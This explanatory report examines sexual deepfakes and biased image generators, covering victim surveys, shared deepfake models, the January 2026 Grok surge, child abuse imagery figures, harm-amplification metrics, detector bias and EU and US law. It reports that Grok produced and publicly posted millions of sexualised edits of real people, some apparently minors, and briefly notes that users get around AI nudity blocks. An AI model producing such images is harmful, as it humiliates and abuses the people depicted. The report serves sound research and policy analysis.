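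People use deepfakes mainly for three purposes, which cause harm in different ways. A fake sexual image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. Fraud and impersonation work only if the target's bank, employer or relative believes the fake, though a few minutes may be enough. Political deception usually needs a larger audience. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can also dismiss a real recording as fake. Offenders likewise claim that genuine evidence of child abuse is AI-generated.

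One image can serve more than one purpose. A fake picture of a minister in a bikini, for example, is both sexual and political.

The share of deepfakes that are sexual depends on what one counts. Begeek's *Grok* (2026) reports a tally by the detection company Resemble AI in which 137 of 821 recorded deepfake attacks, or one in six, involved sexual images. In a tally of attacks, a single fraudulent video call and a large number of sexual images can each count as one case. In the same data, the chatbot Grok accounted for 87% of the files linked to attacks.

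### Surveys of victims

Population surveys come closest to counting victims. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Such surveys miss people who don't know that a fake of them exists, and careless answers can distort a percentage this small.

Figures for teenagers are higher but often count people who were not victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of UK teenagers had "experienced" such an image. Neither figure is a rate of victimisation, because 150 students in a school of 1,000 could have heard of the same fake, and "experienced" may include seeing a picture of someone else.

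### Models made to copy one person

Hawkins and colleagues studied the supply of deepfake tools using data from Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of these were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

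The researchers then examined two popular families of models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face. They read the names and descriptions of about 15,000 variants and found 2,083 that copied real people. Judging by the names, 96% of these people were women. The variants that copied women received 98% of the group's downloads on Civitai.

These figures don't show how many deepfakes people made. One download could lead to no pictures or to thousands, and the researchers generated none themselves, for ethical reasons. They also couldn't see models that people shared privately. Not every deepfake model is meant for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose.

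Only 2,804 users had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, and one of them had uploaded 975. In May 2025, Civitai committed to removing all models of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Removing them from the site does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Ordinary people as targets

Most of the models in the Oxford study copied well-known people, although one woman they copied had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual fakes. They collected everything posted there over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, a third of them videos. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

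Much of the apparent change may come from the choice of website. Cui and colleagues compare their 4chan figure with research on MrDeepFakes, a site that, unlike 4chan, accepted only celebrities as targets. The comparison shows that research on celebrity sites missed many victims, but it can't show how fast the targeting of ordinary people has grown.

The 56% figure is also uncertain because software identified the celebrities. Its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If all the errors were minor celebrities whom the software failed to recognise, the true share of ordinary people would be about 44%. However, users asked for fakes of ordinary people nearly three times as often as for fakes of celebrities, which suggests that the true share is higher than that.

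Like the Oxford team, Cui and colleagues found that a few people produced much of the content, with the most active producer posting 780 items. They counted images and videos, not victims, and many items may show the same person.

### Grok and the images of January 2026

The largest known burst of sexualised images came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted, often to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. Its output rose from about 312,000 images in nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

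The newspaper and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | Newspaper | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Realistic sexualised images of anyone |
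| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The newspaper and the campaign group both used AI models to classify the images and had people check some of the results. Sampling error explains little of the difference between their estimates, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimates differ mainly because they count different groups of people. The newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious figure, while the campaign group also included men and children.

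Neither total is a count of deepfakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) explains that the researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell how many images showed real people, how many people had consented, or how many originals were already sexualised. Their definition also included anyone in swimwear, so a user who asked for an invented woman on a beach would have added to the total.

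The detection company Copyleaks used a narrower definition and estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image per minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The campaign group's total works out at 190 sexualised images per minute. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and looked at one day near the start of the surge.

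The campaign group also found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and from these it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the number found was so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Staff reviewed these images by hand and counted only people who were clearly under 18, which would tend to make the estimate too low.

All these estimates cover only public posts on X, not what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these restrictions did not apply to the app or website. In June 2026, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of a US politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger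 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, uses a stricter standard. Its analysts view each item and count it only if it meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

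*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. If the IWF counted the same way throughout, this rise followed a fall of about a third in still images in 2025, when videos surged. The 2025 total for images and videos together was 14% higher than the 2024 total, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them images.

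The IWF figures depend on what people report and where analysts look, so they are a minimum and give little indication of the total. They also don't count victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that one child may appear many times, and that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. Some of the children may not exist, in which case the image is abuse material but not a deepfake.

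AI-generated child sexual abuse material is still a small part of the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) work. The charity received 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026). The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about one in 630 contained such material.

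Reports from children give a better idea of how many real people are affected. Under-18s in the UK can use Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures depend on the child's own belief and leave out children who don't know about the service or are too ashamed to use it. Part of the rise may be due to greater awareness of the new option.

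US figures are much larger but harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from technology companies, received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 that linked AI to child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could act on. More than 12,000 of the others concerned abuse material found in AI training data.

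### Why more pictures of women would not be a remedy

Women are the main targets in almost every count of sexual deepfakes, yet image generators often leave them out of high-status roles. Both can be true because a group can be scarce in one setting and too common in another. SDXL drew no women for "a competent person", and the model OpenAI trained on filtered data drew almost none for "a ceo", but searches of LAION for words such as "Latina" returned sexual images.

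Adding more pictures of the group therefore doesn't correct how a model portrays it. Suppose 250 of a collection's 1,000 office pictures and 180 of its 200 sexual pictures show women, and the rest show men. About 42% of the pictures of women are sexual, compared with under 3% of the pictures of men. If a developer doubles the pictures of women by collecting more from the same sources, women's share of the office pictures rises from 25% to 40%. But about 42% of the pictures of women are still sexual, and women's share of the sexual pictures rises from 90% to about 95%.

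Adding only 250 office pictures of women would raise women's share of office pictures by the same amount and lower the sexual share of women's pictures to 26%. The effect therefore depends on which pictures a developer adds. Removing sexual pictures would lower the sexual share further, but safety filters can also remove harmless pictures of women, as DALL·E 2's did.

The same attitudes to women may explain both skewed training data and the choice of deepfake targets, but the data don't determine who is targeted. A person who makes a sexual fake of a colleague has already chosen the target and supplies the face, whether or not the model tends to depict engineers as men. A model trained without sexual images would be worse at making the fake because it would have learned less about nudity, regardless of whether it shows women and men in the right proportions.

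### When models sexualise people without being asked

The second link is closer because it concerns what a model adds by itself. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, call it "harm amplification" when a generated image is more harmful than its prompt. In their example, a user asks for "people at a party" and gets women dancing in bikinis. The prompt and the image might each pass a safety check separately, but comparing them shows that the model sexualised women without being asked.

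Harm amplification differs from bias amplification, which compares a model's output with its training data. If most training pictures of parties showed women in bikinis, a model asked for a picture of a party could match that proportion exactly and still amplify harm, because the prompt contained nothing sexual.

Hao and colleagues propose three ways to measure the effect. The first uses one classifier to score how harmful a prompt is and another to score the image. The researchers generated almost two million images from about 497,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and sorted the prompts into five levels of harm. For each level $j$ they set a threshold

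$$y_j = \mu_j + 2\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average harm score of the images at that level and $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation. They then fitted a straight line through the five thresholds. An image counts as amplified if its score is above the line for its prompt.

The second method scores prompts and images on the same scale, divides that scale into equal bands, and flags any image that falls in a higher band than its prompt. With ten bands, a prompt scoring 0.15 is in the second band and an image scoring 0.45 is in the fifth, so the method flags the image.

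The third needs no safety classifier. It uses CLIP to compare the image and the prompt with a list of harmful words:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\cos(h_k, i) - \cos(h_k, p)\big]$$

Here $h_k$, $i$ and $p$ are CLIP's lists of numbers for a harmful word, the image and the prompt, and $\cos$ measures how similar two lists are. If $D$ is large, the image is closer to the harmful words than the prompt is.

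The researchers tested the methods on 1,125 prompts and images from a public contest for finding failures in image generators. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately. The researchers counted an image as amplifying harm if a larger share of raters found the image harmful than found the prompt harmful. The table shows how well each method matched the raters.

| Method | Sexual: flags that were correct | Sexual: cases found | Violent: flags that were correct | Violent: cases found |
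|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each level | 86% | 99% | 46% | 83% |
| Comparison of bands | 91% | 95% | 71% | 55% |
| CLIP | 59% | 92% | 32% | 57% |

The methods are therefore fairly reliable for sexual content and poor for violence. The CLIP figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same test images. The first method also takes its threshold from the model's own typical output, so if a model sexualised nearly everyone, the average would rise and an ordinary sexualised picture would no longer stand out. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed set of images produces skewed thresholds.

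They then compared images of women and men, using the raters to judge harm and software to label gender. Images of women showed unrequested sexual content significantly more often. The difference in violence could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.49). This suggests that the models were not more harmful toward women in every way.

People judged the harm, so a biased safety classifier can't explain the result, though the raters may have had similar biases. Contestants were looking for failures, so the test images can't show how often ordinary users get sexualised pictures. A difference of one rater was also enough for an image to count as amplified.

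More recent experiments suggest that tuning image generators toward human preferences is one cause of this sexualisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising images for PickScore, a reward model that predicts those preferences, sexualised women more than men. This can happen even with no change to the training pictures.

The effect may also vary between groups of women. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 16% of the pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" in the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues. That is about three times the rate at which Leu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged ordinary photographs of women in one collection. The filter might make more errors for some women, but the gap suggests that the model sexualised at least some of the pictures.

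Most of this is representational harm and not deepfakes, because the women in the pictures don't exist. The two overlap when a user uploads a photograph of a real person for a harmless edit and the model sexualises it, producing a sexual deepfake that nobody requested. The Grok estimates can't show how often this happened, because measuring harm amplification requires the prompts. Conger and colleagues describe many users who asked for sexualised edits outright.

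### Whether detectors protect everyone equally

The third link concerns software that tries to tell deepfakes from real recordings. A detector learns from labelled examples, so it may work worse on faces that are rare in its training data. In 2021, Loc Trinh and Yan Liu tested three popular detectors on sets of faces balanced by race and gender, and found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. FaceForensics++, a standard training set for detectors, consisted overwhelmingly of white people, most of them women.

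Scarcity was only part of the problem, because many of the training fakes put one person's face on someone of a different race or gender. Trinh and Liu argued that detectors learned to treat these combinations as signs of fakery. A detector trained on another kind of blended image was biased mainly against Asian women. As with generators, adding faces from a missing group may not be enough if the images contain misleading associations.

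A gap of that size could leave one group with about three times as many undetected fakes as another. For example, a detector that misses 5% of the fakes of one group and 15.7% of the fakes of another would let through 50 and 157 out of 1,000 fakes of each. If a detector also labels real recordings of one group as fake more often, members of that group will find it harder to prove that something happened to them. The 2021 figures don't show how large the gap is today, because both detectors and deepfakes have changed since then.

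Some detection failures have nothing to do with the victim's group. Cui and colleagues first used a commercial detector, which works best on entirely artificial pictures. It classed 2,363 of the 15,902 fake images (about 15%) as real. In these, the software had replaced only the clothing and left the face and background untouched. The researchers identified these fakes with their own detector, which they trained on just 206 images, so a few may be real photographs.

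Equally accurate detectors would help most against fraud and political deception, which depend on people believing the fake. They would help less against sexual deepfakes. A platform can use a detector to find and remove them, but a "made with AI" label doesn't undo the humiliation. One woman whose picture Grok had altered asked for its immediate deletion, although everyone could see that a chatbot had made it.

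### What would remain if every group appeared in proportion

Even if a generator showed every group in exactly its share of the population, in every job and setting, a user could still upload a real woman's photograph and have the generator put her in a bikini. The photograph, rather than the model's default proportions, determines who appears.

The same is true of fraud and political deception. A fraudster copies a finance director because that person can approve a payment, and a propagandist copies a candidate to influence an election. Neither choice depends on how often the model draws people of the target's race or gender. Countering these fakes requires checks on consent and identity, limits on what a model will do with a real person's likeness, or removal after people share them. The EU's ban on nudifiers, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concerns consent, not how often models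 depict each group.

Proportional representation is the wrong goal for deepfake victims. In the Oxford study, 2,008 of the 2,083 models that copied real people copied women. Making as many models of men would equalize the numbers without helping any woman.

Deepfakes can still add to representational harm when they appear in large numbers. By the newspaper's cautious estimate, at least two in five of the images Grok posted in early January sexualised women. Each deepfake among them harmed the woman it showed, and together the images also sexualised women as a group. If developers later train a model on those images, it may learn to portray women the same way.

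## What the law does about deepfakes and about skewed portrayals

In a growing number of countries, a woman can report a sexual deepfake of herself as a crime, but she usually has no legal claim if an image generator almost never draws women as engineers. The table shows this difference in the European Union, which has detailed rules on both AI and discrimination.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Skewed portrayals |
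|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Supplying AI systems that make them, using such systems, and sharing the results | Treating people worse in areas such as work or services, or harassing them |
| Who can complain | The person shown, or anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI rules | Someone who has suffered a disadvantage or is likely to |
| What they must show | A realistic intimate picture of an identifiable person, made without explicit consent | A link from the pictures to a disadvantage or a hostile environment |
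| Who is liable | The system's supplier, its user or the person who shares the picture | Usually the organisation that uses the system |
| Remedy | Fines on companies, and criminal penalties under national law | Damages, if the claim succeeds |

### The EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024. Both apply from 2 December 2026. One covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must be for the generation or alteration itself, so a woman who agreed to pose for a photograph has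 not agreed to a fake nude made from it.

A company can't supply a system meant to make such material, like a nudifier. It also can't supply a general image generator that, without major technical changes, foreseeably and repeatedly produces this material, unless the generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Examples in the regulation's explanatory text include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company must also respond to misuse that it sees or that people report.

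One picture that gets past a safeguard therefore doesn't prove a breach. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of real people but that users can get around the blocks. Regulators will have to decide how often a safeguard can fail before it stops being adequate.

The ban on use applies only to people who intend to make the material. The AI Act also exempts people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a student who fakes a nude of a classmate would be dealt with under criminal law instead.

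Many sexualised pictures also fall outside the ban. The explanatory text excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It counts exposed buttocks as intimate, but an ordinary picture of someone in a bikini would usually be outside the ban. Users often asked Grok for pictures of people in bikinis, so the ban would cover only some of its sexualised images. The ban also doesn't cover invented people, fraudulent video calls or faked political speeches.

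Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The 7% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Before the ban took effect, Lithuania's regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully worked out who would enforce what. National authorities handle much of the enforcement. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties. But the EU regulation gives the European Commission authority over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, which would include Grok on X. Small nudifier sites may be harder to reach than large companies because they can operate from obscure parts of the internet.

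Open models, which people can download and alter, are another difficulty. Köver explains that under the new rules, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. The original developer is not liable for every later misuse.

The ban became law quickly. It was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in early 2026, after the surge of images from Grok. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported the addition because earlier EU rules, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly dealt with how platforms spread these images.

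### Marking pictures as artificial

The AI Act's marking rule is broader than the ban and doesn't depend on consent. Companies that supply image generators must mark the output in a machine-readable format as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

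A mark may help a bank or newspaper recognise a fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a sexual deepfake. The rule could also help with skewed portrayals, although that isn't its purpose. If the marks survive copying and editing, developers could use them to keep generated pictures out of later training sets, which would limit the feedback loop that can make rare groups even rarer in generated pictures.

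### Crimes of making and sharing

Criminal law applies to the individuals whom the AI Act leaves out. Many countries punish people who share sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number also punish people who make or request them, according to Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*.

| Place | What the offence covers | Maximum prison term |
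|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
| Australia, federal law | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered the material |
| Victoria, Australia | Making, sharing or threatening to share | 3 years |
| South Australia | Making or sharing | 2 years |
| United States, federal law | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |

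England and Wales changed their law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Bailie explains that anyone there who deliberately creates or requests an intimate image of another person now commits an offence, unless that person has consented or the accused reasonably believes so. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try these offences.

Some countries have moved to offences based on consent alone, so prosecutors don't have to prove why the offender made the image. Irish law still requires prosecutors to prove that a person who shared an intimate image intended harm or was reckless about causing it. Someone who says a fake was a joke would have a better chance of a defence under the Irish rule.

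The US federal offences come from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries" of an identifiable person. It doesn't punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. Some states go further. Bailie reports that in Florida, making or requesting a fake can bring up to five years in prison. Since May 2026, the federal Act has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

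Many victims care more about getting the picture taken down than about a conviction, which may come long after it has spread. Some countries also let victims seek compensation or a court order for removal. EU member states have until June 2027 to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent.

Most of these laws concern only sexual deepfakes. Denmark has drafted a broader right that would give people more control over AI copies of their face and voice. The draft's use of copyright law for this purpose is disputed.

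### What discrimination law reaches

EU discrimination law protects people on grounds of sex, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. It does not require intent, so a company can break the law without knowing that its software discriminates. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this law generally does not cover a generator that shows almost only white men as chief executives, and calls the result an "accountability gap".

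Suppose a company's image generator almost never draws women as engineers, and a female engineer sues. She could try three kinds of claim:

- Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. The company gives her the same service and the same pictures as a man, so she would have to show that the pictures led to worse treatment, for example in hiring.
- Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. She would need to identify a disadvantage that the law recognises, such as a lost job or a refused loan.
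- Harassment doesn't require a lost job or loan, but the conduct must violate a person's dignity and create a hostile, degrading or similar environment. Pictures that leave women out will rarely do both.

Research on viewers would help her only a little. Glickman and Sharot's experiment supports a general link between generated pictures and people's judgements, but it doesn't show that any employer rejected her because of such pictures.

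If she won, the company that used the generator would usually be liable, even if the skew came from another company's model. Hacker and colleagues argue that the two companies should share liability, because the developer is often better placed to fix the cause. They also reject the defence that a model only reflects existing inequality, since discrimination law exists partly to stop people from repeating past inequality.

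### Testing the claim of a gap

Hacker and colleagues found hardly any court decisions about AI and discrimination, so they base their claim on analogies with older cases. Some of these cases suggest that the gap is narrower than it first appears.

In the *Feryn* case, a company director said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants. The EU's highest court treated the statement as direct discrimination, even though it concerned no particular applicant. A claim can therefore succeed without an identified victim, but the statement must have a real connection to an employer's hiring policy. A careers page filled with generated pictures of white men would come closer to meeting that requirement than a general image generator does, but the pictures still wouldn't amount to a statement that the firm will reject women.

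Two German cases suggest how courts might treat image generators that leave people out. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a bank could use masculine words for all customers on its forms, because this caused women no legal disadvantage. In 2021, a Frankfurt court ruled that Germany's national railway had discriminated against a non-binary customer by making people choose between "Mr" and "Ms". By analogy, a generator might break the law if its menu forces users to describe themselves as male or female, but might not if it only fails to draw non-binary people.

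Other EU laws do little about skewed portrayals. Data protection law and the right to protect one's image or reputation generally apply only when a person is identifiable. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on illegal content, but a picture of a male engineer isn't illegal. Hateful or seriously degrading pictures, however, can count as harassment or hate speech.

The claim of a legal gap therefore holds up for groups that image generators leave out and for milder stereotypes, but not for openly abusive pictures. It is less certain for individual countries, because some have extended the EU rules and Hacker's team did not review every national law.

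American law similarly focuses on decisions about individuals. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, concerns discrimination in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing and loans. An employer's screening software could fall under such a law, but a generator that draws only male engineers would not unless someone used its pictures in one of those decisions. US law also protects speech more strongly than European law does, which makes rules about the content of pictures harder to defend.

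### Bias duties that mostly miss image generators

The AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to look for harmful biases in their training data and take steps to correct them. An ordinary image generator is not high-risk, so this duty usually doesn't apply. Suppliers of the very largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it is uncertain how far this covers who appears in pictures.

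The regulation that banned nudifiers also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as recruitment will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products will start in August 2028. The European Union says it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises lawmakers for reopening key parts of the AI Act before those parts had begun to apply.

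The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias voluntarily. Under EU law, companies need a special reason to process data about people's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. A new article lets suppliers of any AI system use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards, and show that artificial or anonymous data would not be enough. The article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. It covers a group missing from generated pictures only if the gap could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

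Hacker's team proposes extending the duty on training data to general-purpose models. This would help with skew that comes from collecting or filtering data, but not with skew that arises later. Truncation, for example, can remove a group from the output without changing the training data. To address that later skew, a rule would need to cover the finished system at the settings people use.

A duty to test can also fail if the test is badly chosen. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) uses four case studies to show how a discriminatory system can pass common tests and seem fair enough to release. The audit of SDXL suggests that an image generator could pass a test of the prompt "a person" and still draw no women for "a competent person".

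### The US order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that treats some attempts to correct representation as a problem. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in AI as including the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". It also calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", a phrase quoted in the Meltzer Center's *AI Meets DEI*, and gives the Gemini pictures of historical figures as an example.

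The order sets two conditions for large language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" condition requires a model to put historical accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" condition bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

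*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and purchasing. The guidance requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures (Government Executive, 2025). The Department of Energy passed these instructions to its purchasing staff in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

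A company that breaks the terms can lose its contract after a chance to fix the problem, and may have to pay for shutting the system down. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), suppliers must also disclose material such as system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) to show that the model is neutral. The foundation calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

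The order applies to government purchases, with exceptions for national security systems, and doesn't ban diverse pictures. It covers models that answer in ordinary language, so it probably wouldn't cover a separate image generator, but it might cover a chatbot that rewrites a user's request before drawing a picture. Private customers can still buy whatever a company offers, although a company may prefer to sell everyone the same version.

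The neutrality rule treats deliberate and accidental changes differently. If a developer secretly adds "female" to half of all requests for images of engineers, an agency might see this as an intentional ideological judgement. But the rule would not obviously apply if strong guidance cuts the share of women among the engineers from 25% to 4%, because nobody has intended a judgement. The truth-seeking rule might apply, but a request for "an engineer" has no single historically accurate answer.

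The order is better supported on hidden corrections and historical prompts. Wan and colleagues found that phrases asking for diversity made DALL·E 3 less accurate about who took part in historical events. Outside auditors often can't tell whether a skew comes from the model or from instructions added later, and disclosing system prompts could show them. Nizam and Davis propose letting users choose the target, which would fit the exception for judgements that the user requests.

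### Whether the difference is justified

Deepfake law can rely on consent because each picture shows a particular person. Someone who wants to make a sexual picture of a colleague can ask for the colleague's consent first. A court can later determine whether the colleague gave it, without needing to know how many other pictures the system made.

A representation gap appears only across many pictures, and the law has no agreed baseline to compare them with. Fining a company for missing a target that nobody had set would be unfair. Possible baselines include equal shares and shares that match society or an occupation, and Hacker and colleagues also list a desired quota and random selection. The group in the running example makes up 15% of the population. If it makes up 2% of engineers, a developer who matched its share of the population would overshoot its share of the profession by 13 percentage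 points.

Freedom of expression is another reason for caution. The European Union's regulation justifies its deepfake ban as a narrow limit on expression because the ban covers only realistic intimate material of identifiable people who have not consented. A rule on whom to include would affect a very large number of harmless pictures. For this reason, Hacker's team considers mandatory inclusive content largely unsuitable for general law and prefers to let organisations choose how inclusive the output should be, above a minimum level. The US order also illustrates a practical risk, since a government that can require more diversity in pictures could also use that power to require less.

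These are good arguments against legal quotas, but they don't justify having almost no rules. The lack of an agreed baseline matters less in extreme cases. SDXL drew no women in 64 pictures of "a competent person", which is far below an equal split, women's share of the population or any sensible quota. Chance can't explain it either, because if each picture were equally likely to show a woman or a man, a set of 64 with no women would come up less than once in a billion billion tries.

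The need for an individual victim can also leave a large harm without a remedy. If millions of people see pictures that leave out a group, the effect on each member may be too small or too hard to trace for a lawsuit. Hacker and colleagues cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court case that ended legal racial segregation in public schools, to show that courts can recognise an injury to status without a measurable loss of money or opportunity. The court recognised that separation harmed Black children even where buildings and teachers were equal. The researchers stress that they don't equate biased pictures with segregation.

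Product safety law lets regulators act without an individual claimant. The EU deepfake ban already takes this approach, allowing a regulator to act against a generator with poor safeguards before any victim sues. Lawmakers could similarly require large suppliers to run a public set of common prompts at the default settings, measure who appears in the images, and publish the results. This would not require a company to depict anyone or a court to choose between 2%, 15% and 20%.

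Such a duty would have drawbacks. Counting small groups reliably takes thousands of pictures, and the software that labels race makes many mistakes. But a company that produces millions of pictures can afford to make a few hundred thousand more for an audit and publish the error rates with the results. The case for treating deepfakes more severely than skewed portrayals is therefore strong in deciding whom to punish, but much weaker in deciding whether companies should have to measure what their generators show.

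## How laboratories, researchers and the public rank the two risks

In 2022, Google researchers decided not to release an image generator, partly because its pictures were biased. In the safety documents for image models it released in 2026, OpenAI warned of deepfakes but gave no figures on who appears in the pictures. Two companies' choices don't prove a general shift, but bias has also received less attention since early 2025 in a leading international report and at a British government institute.

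### Warnings in research papers

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample of that year's statements and found bias, privacy, jobs and the environment among the topics. Ho and colleagues warned about both fake pictures and biased data in their 2020 diffusion paper. They added that people had long made fakes by hand and that models like theirs only make it easier.

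Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "bias". *A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models* (2022) states that generative models produce samples that "accurately reflect the statistics of their training dataset". The experiments on truncation and guidance show that this accuracy depends on the settings.

*Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis* (2022) warns that models can easily amplify an imbalance in skin tone or gender, and describes the effect of truncation as "under-explored". Maluleke and colleagues measured that effect in faces the same year.

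A few papers connect bias with the loss of rare kinds of image. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020) presents a sampling method for GANs and lists fake news among the dangers of better generators. It also suggests that the method would make GANs less likely to drop under-represented classes, and so "slightly less prone" to bias against under-represented groups. The link to bias is speculative, since those classes need not be social groups.

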